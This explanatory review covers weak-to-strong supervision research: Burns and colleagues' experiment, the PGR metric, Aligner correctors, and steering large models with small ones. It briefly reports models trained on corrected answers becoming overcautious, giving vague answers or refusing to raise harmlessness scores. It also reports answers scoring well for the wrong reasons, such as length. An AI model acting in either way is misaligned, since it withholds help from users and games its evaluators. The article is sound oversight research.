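# Using weaker AI models to correct, guide and train stronger ones: methods, results and limits

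## The original experiment and how success is measured

Weak-to-strong supervision is the use of a less capable AI model to train, correct or guide a more capable one. In ordinary machine learning, people or a larger model supply labels that are better than anything the learner could produce. Researchers began studying the reverse case because they expect to face a similar problem later. If AI systems come to exceed human ability in some field, the people who train them will be the weaker supervisors. Nobody can test that situation in advance, but researchers can approximate it by having a small language model supervise a large one.

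The problem comes from how developers train language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about science, programming and even chess, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are answers for the model to reproduce. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better ones; direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score high. In-context learning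 (ICL) puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern, without changing its weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depend on people who can write a good answer or recognise one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) argues that both methods reach their limit on tasks too hard for people to demonstrate or judge. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) lists the same weakness among the causes of misaligned behaviour. In the standard example, a model writes a million lines of complicated code, and a human reviewer cannot say with confidence whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

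### The procedure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this worry experimentally in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked on a team that OpenAI had formed that year to study the control of systems smarter than people. They hoped that a weak supervisor could elicit abilities from a stronger model rather than teach them. A large base model may already be able to do a task, so the supervisor would only have to show it which task to do. The obvious risk is that the large model learns to copy its supervisor, mistakes included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's answers.

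For each task they trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small base model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its test score is the weak floor. The weak supervisor then labelled a fresh set of examples, getting some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large base model, the strong student, on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when the training data contain no mistakes.

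On the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. The labels were probabilities, such as "70% likely to be true". All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the main results is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

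This procedure still uses correct labels. The weak supervisor learned from the correct answers to half of each language dataset, so those answers reached the student indirectly. Burns and colleagues also checked their students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they kept the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

To put results from different tasks on one scale, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

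PGR = (student − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 75, and the strong ceiling is 90. The student covers 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it does as well as it would have with only correct labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

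### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The language tasks were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned each into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels already worked fairly well. Students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the difference in size between supervisor and student was largest, and the share recovered rose with the size of both models. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap.

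Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. The model read the moves leading up to a puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The weak supervisor was trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

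The third task was the closest to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues took the private data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, in which people had compared pairs of answers, and had the student predict which answer the person preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

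Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but only by a little on reward modeling, the task that mattered most. Burns and colleagues did not think it obvious in advance that students would beat their supervisors, and mathematical explanations came later. The 2023 paper concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, softened this to "may". The softer wording seems right, because the experiment covered only the accuracy of reward models, and nobody went on to train an assistant against them.

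### Letting the student disagree

If a student had unlimited data and fitted the weak labels perfectly, it would reproduce the supervisor exactly and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy against the correct answers often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. But finding that point required correct labels, so stopping there was a way to diagnose the problem rather than a usable method.

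Their main remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. f̂_t(x) is the student's probability rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. α is the weight given to the student's rounded prediction, so the formula amounts to training on the blended target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

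If the weak supervisor gives a question 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's 0.8 counts as 1, so setting α to 0.75 makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, close to the student's original answer. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The weak labels therefore had the most influence at the start, before the student's own predictions on the task were very reliable.

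The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, reports that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks. It also reports that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found only weak evidence of any benefit in a later replication on smaller open models.

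The added term contains no new labels and feeds back only the student's own predictions, which suggests that most of the extra accuracy came from the strong model's pretraining. But Burns and colleagues did add the information that half the answers are yes, by setting the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes. They report that this balancing made little difference for most model pairs and datasets but a significant difference in a few. Balancing is practical only where there are few possible answers, so the loss does not carry over directly to free-form writing.

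### Smaller steps, and more familiar text

For chess, where the problem was the gap between supervisor and student, Burns and colleagues tried a different method called bootstrapping. In this older proposal from alignment research, a model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. They put two intermediate model sizes between the weak supervisor and the final student and used a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of flattening as it had before. In preliminary tests, the gain was small on the language tasks, and there was none on reward modelling. This fits the earlier results, in which a wider gap lowered PGR only in chess.

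With bootstrapping, some of the information comes from the intermediate models, each of which uses what it learned in pretraining to label the puzzles. The last student therefore learns from a much better supervisor than the one at the start of the chain.

The remedy that helped with reward modelling was to first train the base model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations. Burns and colleagues included both good and bad answers and ignored the human ratings. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR and, combined with the "cheating" choice of stopping point, brought PGR to 30–40%. They note that people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the student may have learned something from the text that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

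Many other ideas, including heavier regularization and training on rephrased questions, did not help in early trials. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% correct, but stopped helping when 70–80% were correct.

### What the strong model knew already

If fine-tuning on weak labels mostly elicits existing knowledge, it ought to be possible to reach some of that knowledge without a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks. Five correctly labelled examples in the prompt gave poor results for most model sizes, but for the largest models this became competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels for many tasks. A weak supervisor was hardly essential there. (When the five examples carried weak labels instead, results were worse, and fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat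 them.)

The pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, a solid club standard, so the base models could solve some chess puzzles without fine-tuning. Some large students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse on the puzzles than they had before fine-tuning. PGR compares the student only with the weak supervisor and the ceiling, so it can be above zero even when training made the student worse.

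Burns and colleagues also tested how weak labels change a model's internal activations. They used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on the untouched base model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier for the probe to extract. This is evidence for elicitation, but the method still requires correct labels to train the probe.

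### Where the analogy is weakest

Students in these experiments were surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors' mistakes, and larger students copied them less than smaller ones. A future model might copy human mistakes much better, because it will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing and may predict human judgments very well.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the student could imitate the weak supervisor just by reading the prompt. To every question they added a sentence that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked what the model thought. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, from roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. In a separate test, they gave students labels with a fixed number of errors placed at random, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. So two equally accurate supervisors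 can produce students that perform very differently, depending on whether the student can learn the pattern in the supervisor's errors. Because human errors are not random, this is probably the most serious objection to treating the 2023 numbers as a forecast.

Another doubt is that GPT-4's pretraining text very likely contains questions much like those in the language datasets, with answers written by people. Superhuman knowledge would have no such written record, and may be harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues ran a test on images, with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the weak supervisor. The students were simple classifiers built on two networks that had learned from pictures without category labels. Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so answers seen in pretraining cannot fully explain why students outperform their supervisors.

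### How PGR can mislead

The image experiment also shows that PGR needs careful interpretation, because a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The student built on a ResNet-50 reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The student built on a vision transformer reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. The second student's PGR was lower because its ceiling was further above AlexNet's score.

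A narrow gap between the weak floor and the ceiling is a bigger problem. If the floor is 80, the student scores 81.5 and the ceiling is 82, PGR is 0.75. That looks better than the 0.5 in the earlier example, but this student gained only 1.5 points, compared with 15 in that example. If a rerun moved the student's score half a point down or up, PGR would be 0.5 or 1.

Published figures show the same magnification. In one text-classification result from *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the student's accuracy was 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042, so the uncertainty was almost five times as large in PGR. These figures imply a comfortable gap of about 21 points between floor and ceiling. With a gap of 2 points, the same 0.9-point uncertainty in accuracy would have become 45 points of PGR. PGR becomes meaningless when the gap is close to zero,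 so EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly.

The floor and ceiling of the scale also depend on researchers' choices. Burns and colleagues used a small model fine-tuned on the task as their floor, while *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), which deals with mathematics problems, uses the score of small ready-made chat models. A lower floor raises PGR even if the student's score stays the same. If the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, moving the floor from 60 to 45 raises PGR from 0.5 to 0.67. Burns and colleagues also found that training their reward models on the text of the conversations first improved the models trained on correct labels, so they rightly raised the ceiling to match. The ceiling is therefore the best result of one training recipe, rather than a measure of everything the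 strong model knows.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a comparison that PGR leaves out. Training the weak supervisor requires correct labels, which could instead be used to train the strong model directly. The paper's outperforming ratio compares these two approaches by their excess error, meaning error beyond the unavoidable minimum. It divides the excess error of a strong model trained on those few correct labels by that of the weakly supervised student. If the ratio is below 1, direct training would have given a better model with less computation.

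PGR is still in use, however. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, made it the score that AI agents tried to raise, and also reported what the strong model could do from a prompt alone. To interpret a PGR for any method that grew out of the 2023 experiment, a reader needs to know what the strong model could do without the supervision, what the ceiling was, and who produced the supervision, including any correct answers or stronger models used in the process.

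## Aligner: a small model that rewrites a large model's answers

In the 2023 experiment, the weak supervisor had to answer every question itself, and the strong student learned from those answers. In *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the large model answers first, and a small model then rewrites the answer to make it more helpful and less harmful. The Peking University group presented this as a new form of weak-to-strong supervision.

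The large model is called the upstream model because the small one takes its answers as input. Aligner doesn't change the upstream model's weights and needs only the text of its answers, so it works even on commercial models whose weights are secret. For the same reasons, one trained Aligner can rewrite answers from many upstream models.

### Learning to edit

Ji and colleagues started with about 27,000 questions and had eight open models answer them. The models had 7 to 33 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training ("7B" in a model's name means 7 billion parameters). GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving acceptable ones unchanged. This produced about 50,000 triples of a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c.

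Aligner is a small language model μ, fine-tuned on these triples to minimise

L = −E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

Here μ(y_c | y_o, x) is the probability that the small model assigns to the corrected answer given the question and the original answer, and E is the average over the training set. This is ordinary SFT with the original answer added to the input. The small model learns to supply the difference between the original answer and the corrected one, called the correction residual.

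Ji and colleagues also justify this loss mathematically. Let π be the upstream model and π′ the two models working together. The combined system can arrive at y_c from any original answer y_k, so

π′(y_c | x) = Σ_k μ(y_c | y_k, x) · π(y_k | x) ≥ μ(y_c | y_o, x) · π(y_o | x)

The inequality holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking negative logarithms gives

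−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x)

The left side is the SFT loss of the combined system. The last term does not depend on the small model, so minimising L lowers an upper bound on that loss. But the bound is very loose, because any particular paragraph-long answer is extremely unlikely, which makes −log π(y_o | x) large. It is usually larger still when another model wrote the original answer. The derivation is therefore little help in predicting whether an Aligner trained on the answers of small open models can correct GPT-4, which only experiments can settle.

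Ji and colleagues first trained the small model to copy, using examples in which the "corrected" answer was identical to the original, and then trained it on corrections. This warm-up teaches the model to leave text unchanged by default. It improved the final results on two safety test sets, although the researchers found it hard to determine how much warm-up was best.

Editing an answer should require less ability than writing one, because the original already contains most of the content. In one example from the paper, an angry parent writes that their daughter watched YouTube against their instructions. Alpaca-7B, an early chat model without safety training, recommends taking away her tablet. Aligner-7B rewrites the answer to acknowledge the parent's anger, suggest talking about the rules and propose a way for the daughter to earn back her privileges. A small model can make this kind of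 change even if it has little knowledge that the large model lacks.

This argument is strongest for tone and safety. To correct a mathematical proof, a model has to find the wrong step, which may be almost as hard as solving the problem.

Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the trained model's activations that controls how heavily it edits. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the output from a straight copy to a much heavier rewrite, and the amount of editing changed almost linearly (R² of about 0.93). Aligner can therefore edit an answer to varying degrees, as well as copy or replace it.

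### What a gain of 28.6% means

To score Aligner, judges compared each original answer with its rewritten version. Ji and colleagues then calculated

ω = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

Suppose that Aligner's version wins 400 comparisons, loses 200 and ties 100. The score is (400 − 200)/700, or +28.6%. An Aligner with 200 wins, no losses and 500 ties would get the same score. The paper describes such scores as percentage improvements in helpfulness or harmlessness, but they are net win rates. They don't measure how much better the answers became, because a slightly better answer counts as much as a far better one.

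### Results on 11 upstream models

Ji and colleagues trained Aligners of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to 11 upstream models. The test questions came from five collections. One contains emotional messages that call for empathy, and another contains conversations to summarise. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are made up of questions that invite harmful answers, and TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong. These are some of the net scores for Aligner-7B:

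| Upstream model | Empathy | Dialogue summaries | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +27.7% | +6.2% | +18.6% | +25.8% | −1.2% |
| Claude 2 | +90.4% | +10.4% | +58.4% | +30.3% | +2.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | +99.4% | +78.7% | +34.9% | +47.0% | +11.8% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +95.0% | +70.1% | +5.2% | +2.4% | +9.1% |
| Average of all 11 | +82.5% | +55.2% | +27.6% | +21.2% | +4.0% |

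Most scores are positive, and many are large. Models with little safety training, such as Alpaca-7B, had the biggest harmlessness gains. Llama2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, gained only 2.4% on BeaverTails, and its helpfulness score on HarmfulQA was −6.6%.

Aligner barely changed the factual accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest model. GPT-4's TruthfulQA scores fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% with the three sizes of Aligner, which contradicts the paper's claim that Aligner-7B markedly improved GPT-4 on all five test sets. An appendix table also gives +0.9% for what appears to be the same comparison as the −0.5% in the main table, so changes this small are best treated as zero.

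The mathematics results follow the same pattern. On MATH, a set of high-school-level problems, Aligner-7B improved Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.83% but GPT-4 by only 0.11%. A corrector can fix errors it can detect, and a 7B model from 2023 detected few of GPT-4's errors.

The paper also reports Aligner-7B's average helpfulness gain as 68.9% in the abstract and conclusion but 21.9% in the results section. It does not explain the difference, but the two figures seem to come from different test sets. The 68.9% figure equals the mean of the averages for empathy (82.5%) and dialogue summaries (55.2%). The 21.9% figure equals the mean of the helpfulness averages for BeaverTails (27.6%) and HarmfulQA (16.1%).

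The lower figure is better to quote alongside the paper's 23.8% gain in harmlessness, because both come from the same questions. Ji and colleagues describe a training set of 4,300 prompts from the empathy collection, so the very high empathy scores may partly result from training on similar material.

Some of the improvement in scores may also come from answer length, because judges often favour longer answers. Aligner made Claude 2's answers more than three times as long on average, and GPT-4's about 60% longer. But length can't explain all of the improvement, because Aligner shortened the Llama2 chat models' answers and still improved most of their scores.

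GPT-4's refusals were often a single sentence, and some of its gains came from Aligner adding an explanation or an alternative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the names of brothels in Tokyo, and GPT-4 refuses without elaborating. Aligner-13B's rewrite keeps the refusal and suggests attending local events to meet people, which is an improvement only if it meets the user's needs.

### Who supplied the corrections

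Aligner is smaller than most of the models it corrected, but much of its training data came from stronger sources. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections in that data, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. (The paper doesn't account for the remaining 23%, which may be answers that needed no change.) When Aligner-7B edits an answer from GPT-4, it is partly applying what it learned from GPT-4's own corrections.

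This is closer to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, than to the 2023 experiment. The finding is still useful because a developer can pay once for good corrections and reuse them on many models. If a model had more than 70 billion parameters and there were no stronger model to write the corrections, the developer would need another source for them.

GPT-4 was also one of the judges, so it may have favoured edits that resembled its own. Ji and colleagues had annotators verify its verdicts, but this is a weak check because the annotators worked from GPT-4's preliminary judgments and reasoning. Their double-blind human evaluation is better evidence. When Aligner-2B corrected GPT-4's answers, the net harmlessness score was 25.4% from people and 29.2% from GPT-4. For helpfulness, the scores were 14.0% and 12.5%. Bias in GPT-4's judging therefore seems unlikely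 to explain most of the gains, at least for the four upstream models in the human evaluation.

Ji and colleagues also asked upstream models to critique and revise their own answers. This raised GPT-4's helpfulness score by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for Aligner-7B. Aligner-7B improved harmlessness more, by 26.9% compared with 15.3% for self-revision. The helpfulness result shows that GPT-4 already had the knowledge to write more helpful answers when prompted to revise them.

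Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on their correction data and compared it with the original Alpaca-7B followed by Aligner. The combination with Aligner had a net win rate of 23.1% on helpfulness and was level on harmlessness. The same data helped more when it was used to train a model to edit answers than when it was used to train a model to produce the corrected answers directly. However, Aligner requires running a second model on every answer.

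### Training the large model on corrected answers

So far the upstream model has stayed the same. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues propose using Aligner to train it, which is closer to weak-to-strong supervision as Burns and colleagues defined it:

1. The strong model answers a question.
2. Aligner rewrites the answer.
3. The strong model trains on the rewritten answer and becomes the student.

The attraction is that the label should contain the student's own knowledge as well as the weak model's corrections.

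They tried this with SFT on the rewritten answers, and with RLHF and DPO, which treated each rewritten answer as better than the original. These are the net scores against each student before training, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

| Student | Corrector | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
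| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Aligner-13B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

SFT improved both helpfulness and safety at all three sizes. RLHF and DPO made every student trained with them safer, but they badly damaged Alpaca-7B's helpfulness. After DPO, Alpaca-7B lost more than half of its helpfulness comparisons against its original version. The 70B student has results only for SFT, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage would shrink further in a larger model.

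Ji and colleagues say that the students became too cautious and gave vague, uninformative answers. This is plausible, since a model can raise its harmlessness score by refusing. They also suggest that RLHF loses information because it trains a reward model and then the language model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO skips the separate reward model and did worse. Preference training also pushes a model away from the answer marked as worse, so it can make the model worse when the comparison is unreliable.

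The successful SFT run kept all of Aligner's gain in harmlessness but less than half of its gain in helpfulness. When Aligner edited each answer, Alpaca-7B's average gains on the same two collections were 36.6% in helpfulness and 58.9% in harmlessness. After SFT on the edited answers, they were 14.0% and 63.7%.

A note under the results undermines the main claim of this experiment. According to the note, Alpaca-7B wrote the original answers in the training data. The procedure calls for each student to answer first, but the 13B and 70B students apparently learned from a 7B model's answers, edited by a small Aligner. None of the larger students' own knowledge went into those labels. The experiment then becomes a variation on the 2023 procedure, with text in place of yes-or-no labels. (The note also names Aligner-7B as the corrector throughout, whereas the results list Aligner-13B for the 70B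 student.)

The questions also came from Aligner's own training set. Aligner had already trained on corrected answers to them, many written by GPT-4 or human annotators, so it may have partly reproduced those answers. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by having their supervisor model label examples it had not trained on.

The students still improved over their starting points, but the experiment cannot show that a weak model's corrections caused this. Training the same students directly on the GPT-4 and human corrections would have been a useful control, and *Discrepancies are Virtue* recommends this kind of comparison. The experiment also has no strong ceiling, so PGR cannot be calculated.

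### Several rounds of training

In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues tested training over several rounds. Developers often repeat RLHF, but the model's answers grow less like those in the stored comparisons. The reward model then scores text unlike its training data, and the language model's answers may score highly for the wrong reasons, such as length.

Aligner can supply new preference pairs for training. The current model writes an answer A, Aligner rewrites it as A*, and the pair goes into the next round of RLHF or DPO with A* marked as better. This keeps the training data close to the model's current output.

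The Aligner paper tested this on Alpaca2-7B with three rounds of data from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human comparisons covering safety and helpfulness. Repeated rounds of ordinary RLHF and DPO made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe. When Aligners trained on the same data produced new pairs for each round, safety improved and helpfulness rose in every round.

This result seems to conflict with the drop in helpfulness that Alpaca-7B suffered after a single round of RLHF or DPO. The Aligners here were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF instead of the GPT-4 and human corrections, and the base model was different, but the paper doesn't test which change mattered. The experiment used only a 7B student and added new human comparisons in every round, so it is better evidence for Aligner as a way to get more out of human feedback than for supervision by a weak model alone.

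### Stream Aligner: correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner has to wait until the upstream model finishes and then write the whole answer again, which causes a delay and makes the final text depend heavily on what the small model can write. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems. The upstream model writes one sentence, the small model copies or corrects it, and the upstream model continues from the result.

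The training examples have the same form as before, with the text so far added to the input. If q is the question, p the text so far, y¹ the original next sentence and y² its correction, the loss is −E[log μ(y² | y¹, q + p)].

This change matters most in mathematics, where the large model can work out the remaining steps of a solution itself if the small model repairs an early mistake. It also shortens the delay before the first word, which was about ten times as long with Aligner.

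On MATH problems from the three easiest levels, a 2B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 6.1 percentage points. An 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points, and a 70B corrector raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds of correction. Lou and colleagues infer from these similar gains that most of the useful knowledge comes from the upstream model. The comparison supports this, because a much larger corrector should have helped more if it were solving the problems itself.

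The corrections again came from strong models (GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat). A 2B model learned from them where to intervene, but that does not show that it could have found the mistakes without their help. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs fairly high-quality training data and that small correctors struggle with very difficult, unfamiliar inputs.

The safety results are much less convincing. With a 2B corrector on Llama2-70B-Chat, Lou and colleagues report round 7 gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, measured by the same net win rate as Aligner. Harmlessness was negative in 6 of the 11 rounds, and it jumped from −32.7% to +9.7% and back to −23.1% in consecutive rounds. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% in round 3 and fell to 9.9% by round 10, as the answers became too long. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation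 by GPT-4, the judge. A developer would also need a way to tell that round 7 was the time to stop.

The Stream Aligner paper lists the original Aligner's scores as 21.3% and 7.2%, exactly what the 2024 paper reported for Aligner-2B on HarmfulQA. Stream Aligner's own scores came from other test questions, so the comparison probably uses results from two different tests.

### Tests by other researchers

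Later tests of Aligner on newer models have had mixed results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) ran a 7B Aligner on answers from three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A panel of three language models judged the rewritten answers better 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the test set. These are ordinary win rates, where 50% means no difference.

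But base models write poor answers to begin with, and ordinary chat models could improve them too. When Azmat and colleagues at IBM Research asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to do the rewriting, it had a higher average win rate than Aligner on all six test sets. When a different panel, made up of reward models, judged the answers, Llama won on five of the six. The judges often disagreed, so small differences between methods mean little. Still, by 2025 a general chat model of about the same size could do Aligner's job without special training.

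Aligner made the base models much safer. Azmat and colleagues gave the models 313 forbidden requests and scored their answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (most harmful). Aligner lowered the average score from 0.390 to 0.026 for Mistral-7B and from 0.446 to 0.079 for Granite-3.3-8B. Putting four worked examples in the prompt (in-context learning) was less effective than Aligner on Mistral, with an average of 0.094, but more effective on Granite, with an average of 0.033.

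The researchers also checked whether Aligner leaves good answers alone, by treating any heavily rewritten answer as one that Aligner had flagged as harmful. On a test set designed to catch excessive caution, around half of the heavily rewritten answers had originally been harmless. Training Aligner to copy answers during the warm-up evidently doesn't always stop it from rewriting harmless ones.

Chen, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DiffPO*, tested Aligner on a harder case, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. With Aligner, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a set of general questions graded by GPT-4, fell from 6.78 to 4.82. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another general test, fell from 36.8% to 32.5%. Its harmlessness score rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.96. Ji and colleagues had reported MT-Bench gains for all 11 of their older upstream models, so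 Aligner does not seem to work as well on better models.

Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method and limited answers to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their exact numbers deserve some caution. Still, the results of their own method, which also trains one model to rewrite another's answers, support the same conclusion. A corrector built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct left that model's AlpacaEval 2 score almost unchanged, at 36.4%, while one built on the 9B version of Google's Gemma 2 raised it to 55.8%. This suggests that on general questions the quality of a rewrite depends largely on the corrector's own ability.

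Very small correctors have the most trouble. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) compares Aligners of about 1B and 3B parameters with a rival method that adjusts the large model's token probabilities as it writes. The Aligners did worse, tended to repeat themselves and handled long texts poorly. The rival method's inventors again ran the comparison, but the result fits the other evidence that rewriting a full answer takes more ability than Ji and colleagues' argument about editing suggests.

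In a more recent design, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026, *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*) replace the small separate model with adapters, small sets of extra weights that run on the upstream model itself. One adapter identifies which of six kinds of harm an answer contains, and another, trained for that kind of harm, rewrites the answer. Using the same model saves time because it can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. The corrector also has all of the large model's knowledge, and its guidance comes from the safe answers in its training data instead of from a weaker model.

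## Steering a large model with the difference between two small ones

Aligner needs a small model that can write a complete new answer, and very small models do this badly. Another group of methods leaves the writing to the large model and uses small models only to shift its choice of words. Researchers compare two versions of one small model, from before and after fine-tuning, and apply the difference to the large model.

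A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Steering changes the scores first:

steered score = large model's score + β × (tuned small model's score − untuned small model's score)

β sets the strength of the steering, and the early experiments mostly used 1. Suppose that the large model gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0, and that fine-tuning changed the small model's scores for them by −1, +1 and 0. The steered scores are 1, 2 and 0. The first two tokens had probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.24, and now they swap.

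Only the change in the small model's scores matters, so an error present both before and after tuning cancels out. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but can't identify the right city. The large untuned model gives a higher score to the right city than to the wrong one, but it may answer with his year of birth instead. Adding the small models' difference to the large model's scores produces the right city.

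### The difference as a reward

The formula comes from the mathematics of RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known form:

π_tuned(y | x) = π_untuned(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, r is the reward divided by the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

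r(x, y) = log π_tuned(y | x) − log π_untuned(y | x) + log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities ranks those answers in the same order as the reward. Researchers call this difference the implicit reward. This works for any fine-tuned model, even one trained without a reward, because there is always some reward for which that model would be the best solution.

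If we replace π_untuned in the first equation with a large model and keep the small models' reward, we get the steering formula with β = 1. The formula is exact only for whole answers. There are too many possible answers to add up their probabilities, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale probabilities one token at a time, which ignores how each token affects the rest of the answer.

### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning

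Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford called the method emulated fine-tuning. They wanted to know which abilities grow with the scale of pretraining and which with the scale of fine-tuning. They paired 7B models from the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families with 65B, 70B and 180B base models, respectively. GPT-4 judged the answers to 512 prompts.

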